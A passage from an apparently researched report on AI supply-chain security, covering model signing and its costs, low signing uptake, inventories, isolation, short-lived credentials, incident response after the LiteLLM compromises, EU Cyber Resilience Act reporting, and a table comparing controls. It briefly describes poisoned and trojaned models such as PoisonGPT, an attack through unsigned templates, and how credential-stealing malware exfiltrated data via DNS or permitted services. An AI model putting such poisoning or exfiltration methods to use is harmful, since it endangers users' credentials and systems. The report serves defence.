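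Meiklejohn and colleagues consider two main objections to adopting a model-signing standard now. One is that AI tools are changing too quickly for a standard to last. They reply that model hubs can add signing to their upload process without changing the tools people use to train and run models. The other is the computing time signing requires, which they measured on a powerful server. Signing Llama-3.1-8B (about 30 GB) took 1.5 seconds, and signing Llama-3.1-405B (about 2,276 GB) took 32 minutes. Nearly all of that time went on reading and hashing the files, and the signature itself added about half a second.

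The time it takes to sign a model is therefore a weak objection for developers, who sign it once. But users also have to hash the whole model to verify it, and a company that loads a very large model on many servers might not want to wait half an hour each time.

A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that a signature doesn't show that a model is safe. The people behind PoisonGPT could have signed their model, and the signature would have been valid. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents signing as an answer to how hubs can ensure that models are "authentic and safe", but signing only helps with authenticity. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this, and write that a signature alone gives users "no information about what a model actually does".

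A proposed method would let developers prove whether a particular item was in their training data without revealing the rest, which could help after someone discovers a poisoned document. Proving that a developer trained the model as described is much harder, and no existing method is efficient enough to be practical for large models.

Signing is still useful for the narrower problem of replaced files. It would protect users against someone with a stolen hub token, provided that the thief couldn't also sign as the real developer. One of the paper's suggestions is to let the hub confirm the signer's identity so that signing needs no extra step, but a thief who controlled the hub account might then be able to sign too, and the forged signature would be visible only in the public log.

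### Who signs, and who checks?

Few developers have signed their models. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fewer than 2 per cent of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature. PyPI once had a similar feature for packages but removed it because few projects used it and users couldn't verify many of the signatures. Packages on Maven Central, Java's main package registry, are signed because the registry requires it. This suggests that registries can get far more signatures by making signing compulsory or automatic than by leaving it optional.

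NVIDIA is the main exception among model developers. It signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and most downloads probably go unchecked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that even for NVIDIA's signed models, checking the signature at download remains a manual step. Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence of such checks in the GitHub projects they examined. One Red Hat product includes software that automatically verifies a model's signature before allowing it to start in Kubernetes. Nobody seems to have published how many organisations use this software.

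The signature also has to cover what the user runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that developers often leave unsigned, and finds that signing and checking the complete set of files would prevent it. A more common problem is that people run altered copies. Many use quantised models, whose weights someone has rounded to save memory. Rounding changes the files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and the user has to trust whoever made the copy.

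Fine-tuning causes the same problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that some systems combine several models, templates and adapters (small sets of extra weights) at run time. A signature on each part doesn't show that somebody approved the combination.

Organisations can test components as well as verify their signatures before using them. Model scanners, trigger detectors and data filters catch some attacks that signature checks miss, and device attestation catches some attacks on firmware, but none of these methods can establish that a component is harmless.

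### Keeping an inventory

An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a system with their versions, suppliers and ideally hashes. Inventories for AI systems also list models and their training datasets. CycloneDX, a common inventory format, is an international standard and includes a type of inventory for machine learning.

An inventory helps a company find compromised packages but doesn't block them. After an announcement like LiteLLM's in October, a company with a good inventory can search for version 1.107.0 instead of asking every team whether it uses the package. This is especially helpful for packages installed as dependencies of other software.

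However, inventories can easily be incomplete. An inventory of the finished product may leave out the tools used to build it, such as the security scanner through which the March attack reached LiteLLM. Build servers also install packages for a single job and then delete everything, so an inventory made the next day would not show them. A company needs records of what those servers installed and when. A model's inventory depends on what the developer discloses about the training data, and a dishonest developer can leave things out.

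### Limiting what a bad component can do

Some malicious components will get through, so it matters what they can access when they run. A company can open an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and has no connection to other systems. A credential stealer hidden in the file would still run, but there would be nothing worth taking. Containers alone are a weaker barrier, as the flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit showed.

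The same idea applies to release pipelines. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to split LiteLLM's pipeline into four separate environments: two for tests, one for security scans and one for publishing.

Working systems can't be cut off from the network completely, but many need to contact only a few addresses. The retailer's assistant, for example, has to reach its model, the order database and an email service. If the network blocks everything else, a credential stealer can't easily send out what it has collected. TecnoAndroid reports that the October malware sent stolen data to a web domain with LiteLLM's name in it. Every hour it also checked a page on GitHub and downloaded more code from another server. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped it from sending the stolen data to that domain and probably from downloading the extra code.

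Attackers can work around such a list by using a service that the company has to allow, such as GitHub, which build servers generally need. Torchtriton hid its stolen data in DNS queries, and postmark-mcp sent its stolen data through the email service it was supposed to use.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft. In October, the attacker began testing stolen credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, by which time a credential valid for one hour would have expired. But an attacker can automate the testing to start sooner, and malware that is still running can request a new credential when the old one expires. Keys for AI models are often permanent, but a company can give each application its own key with a spending limit. The limit caps the bill a thief can run up, and separate keys let the company cancel one without interrupting other applications.

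None of this changes what a trojaned or poisoned model answers, only what the application can do as a result.

### Responding to a bad component

Removing the malicious package is the easy part of the response, and it isn't enough. In Help Net Security's report, Aikido's researcher Ilyas Makari advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 to assume that their credentials had been stolen, even if they had since updated. A sensible order of work, based on what went wrong in the known cases, is:

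1. Find every machine that could have run the component, including build servers and containers.
2. Disconnect those machines, save their logs and rebuild them from clean copies.
3. Revoke every credential that the malicious code could have read, working from a machine known to be clean.
4. Test that the old credentials no longer work.
5. Check whether anyone used them before the revocation.

The second step comes before the third because a stealer that is still running will take the new credentials too. Investigating can also restart the stealer, so LiteLLM advised users not to run pip on an affected machine, IT-Administrator reports. LiteLLM also warned that a machine may still be infected even if a search finds none of the malware's known files.

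Both suppliers failed at the third and fourth steps before the LiteLLM attacks. Aqua replaced Trivy's credentials gradually, and LiteLLM left its leaked master key active. Trying the old key would have taken LiteLLM a few seconds and shown that it still worked.

The last step requires good logs, and attackers sometimes delete them. According to LiteLLM's early account of the October attack, the attacker used the third stolen GitHub account to delete records of the automated steps that had produced the release. A copy of those records on a separate system would have survived.

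How quickly a supplier responds also depends on people, as LiteLLM's delay in removing its Docker images showed. A supplier whose software is used worldwide needs someone on call at all hours who has permission to withdraw a release.

### What the EU requires suppliers to report

Users can respond to a problem only after they learn of it. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. An incident is severe if, among other things, it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems, as a hijacked release can.

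The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month of the fuller notification. It must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

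These duties fall on the manufacturer, so a retailer that only uses a compromised package doesn't have to report it under the Act. Data-protection law may still apply if the attacker took customers' details. The Act also largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer who maintains a package used by thousands of companies may have no duty to report anything.

The October attacker needed less than five hours, so even a punctual report may come too late to prevent the first misuse of stolen credentials. The Act is more likely to help by warning users who would otherwise not have heard of an attack, and by giving authorities a fuller record of such attacks. From December 2027 it will also require manufacturers to keep an inventory of at least their products' direct dependencies. An inventory that met only this minimum would omit LiteLLM if it was installed as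 a dependency of another package.

### How the controls compare

The table assumes that people use each control properly, which the figures on pinning and signing suggest is often not the case.

| Control | Stops | Limits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Moved container tags; files swapped after pinning | Hijacked releases, until someone updates the pin | Components that were already malicious; hardware |
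| Waiting before updates | Malicious packages that others find and remove during the wait | Packages that take longer to find | Container tags, trojaned weights, poisoned data, hardware |
| Trusted Publishing | Uploads with a stolen permanent PyPI token | – | Hijacked pipelines, confusing package names, every route other than packages |
| Build attestation, checked against the expected source | Packages and images built outside the official pipeline or from another source | Tampering during the build | Malicious code in the official source |
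| Model signing | Model files changed after signing | Impersonation, if the user checks who signed | Trojans and poisoned data already in the model; parts left unsigned |
| Component inventory | – | Harm from any known bad component, by speeding up the search | Components and build tools that nobody recorded |
| Isolation and restricted networks | Theft of credentials kept elsewhere | Malicious packages, model files and agent tools | Wrong answers from trojaned or poisoned models; misuse of permitted services |
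| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Theft by any malicious code | Malware that can request new credentials |
| Revocation | Further use of the revoked credentials | Attacks on other packages with stolen tokens | Data already copied; credentials that nobody listed or revoked |
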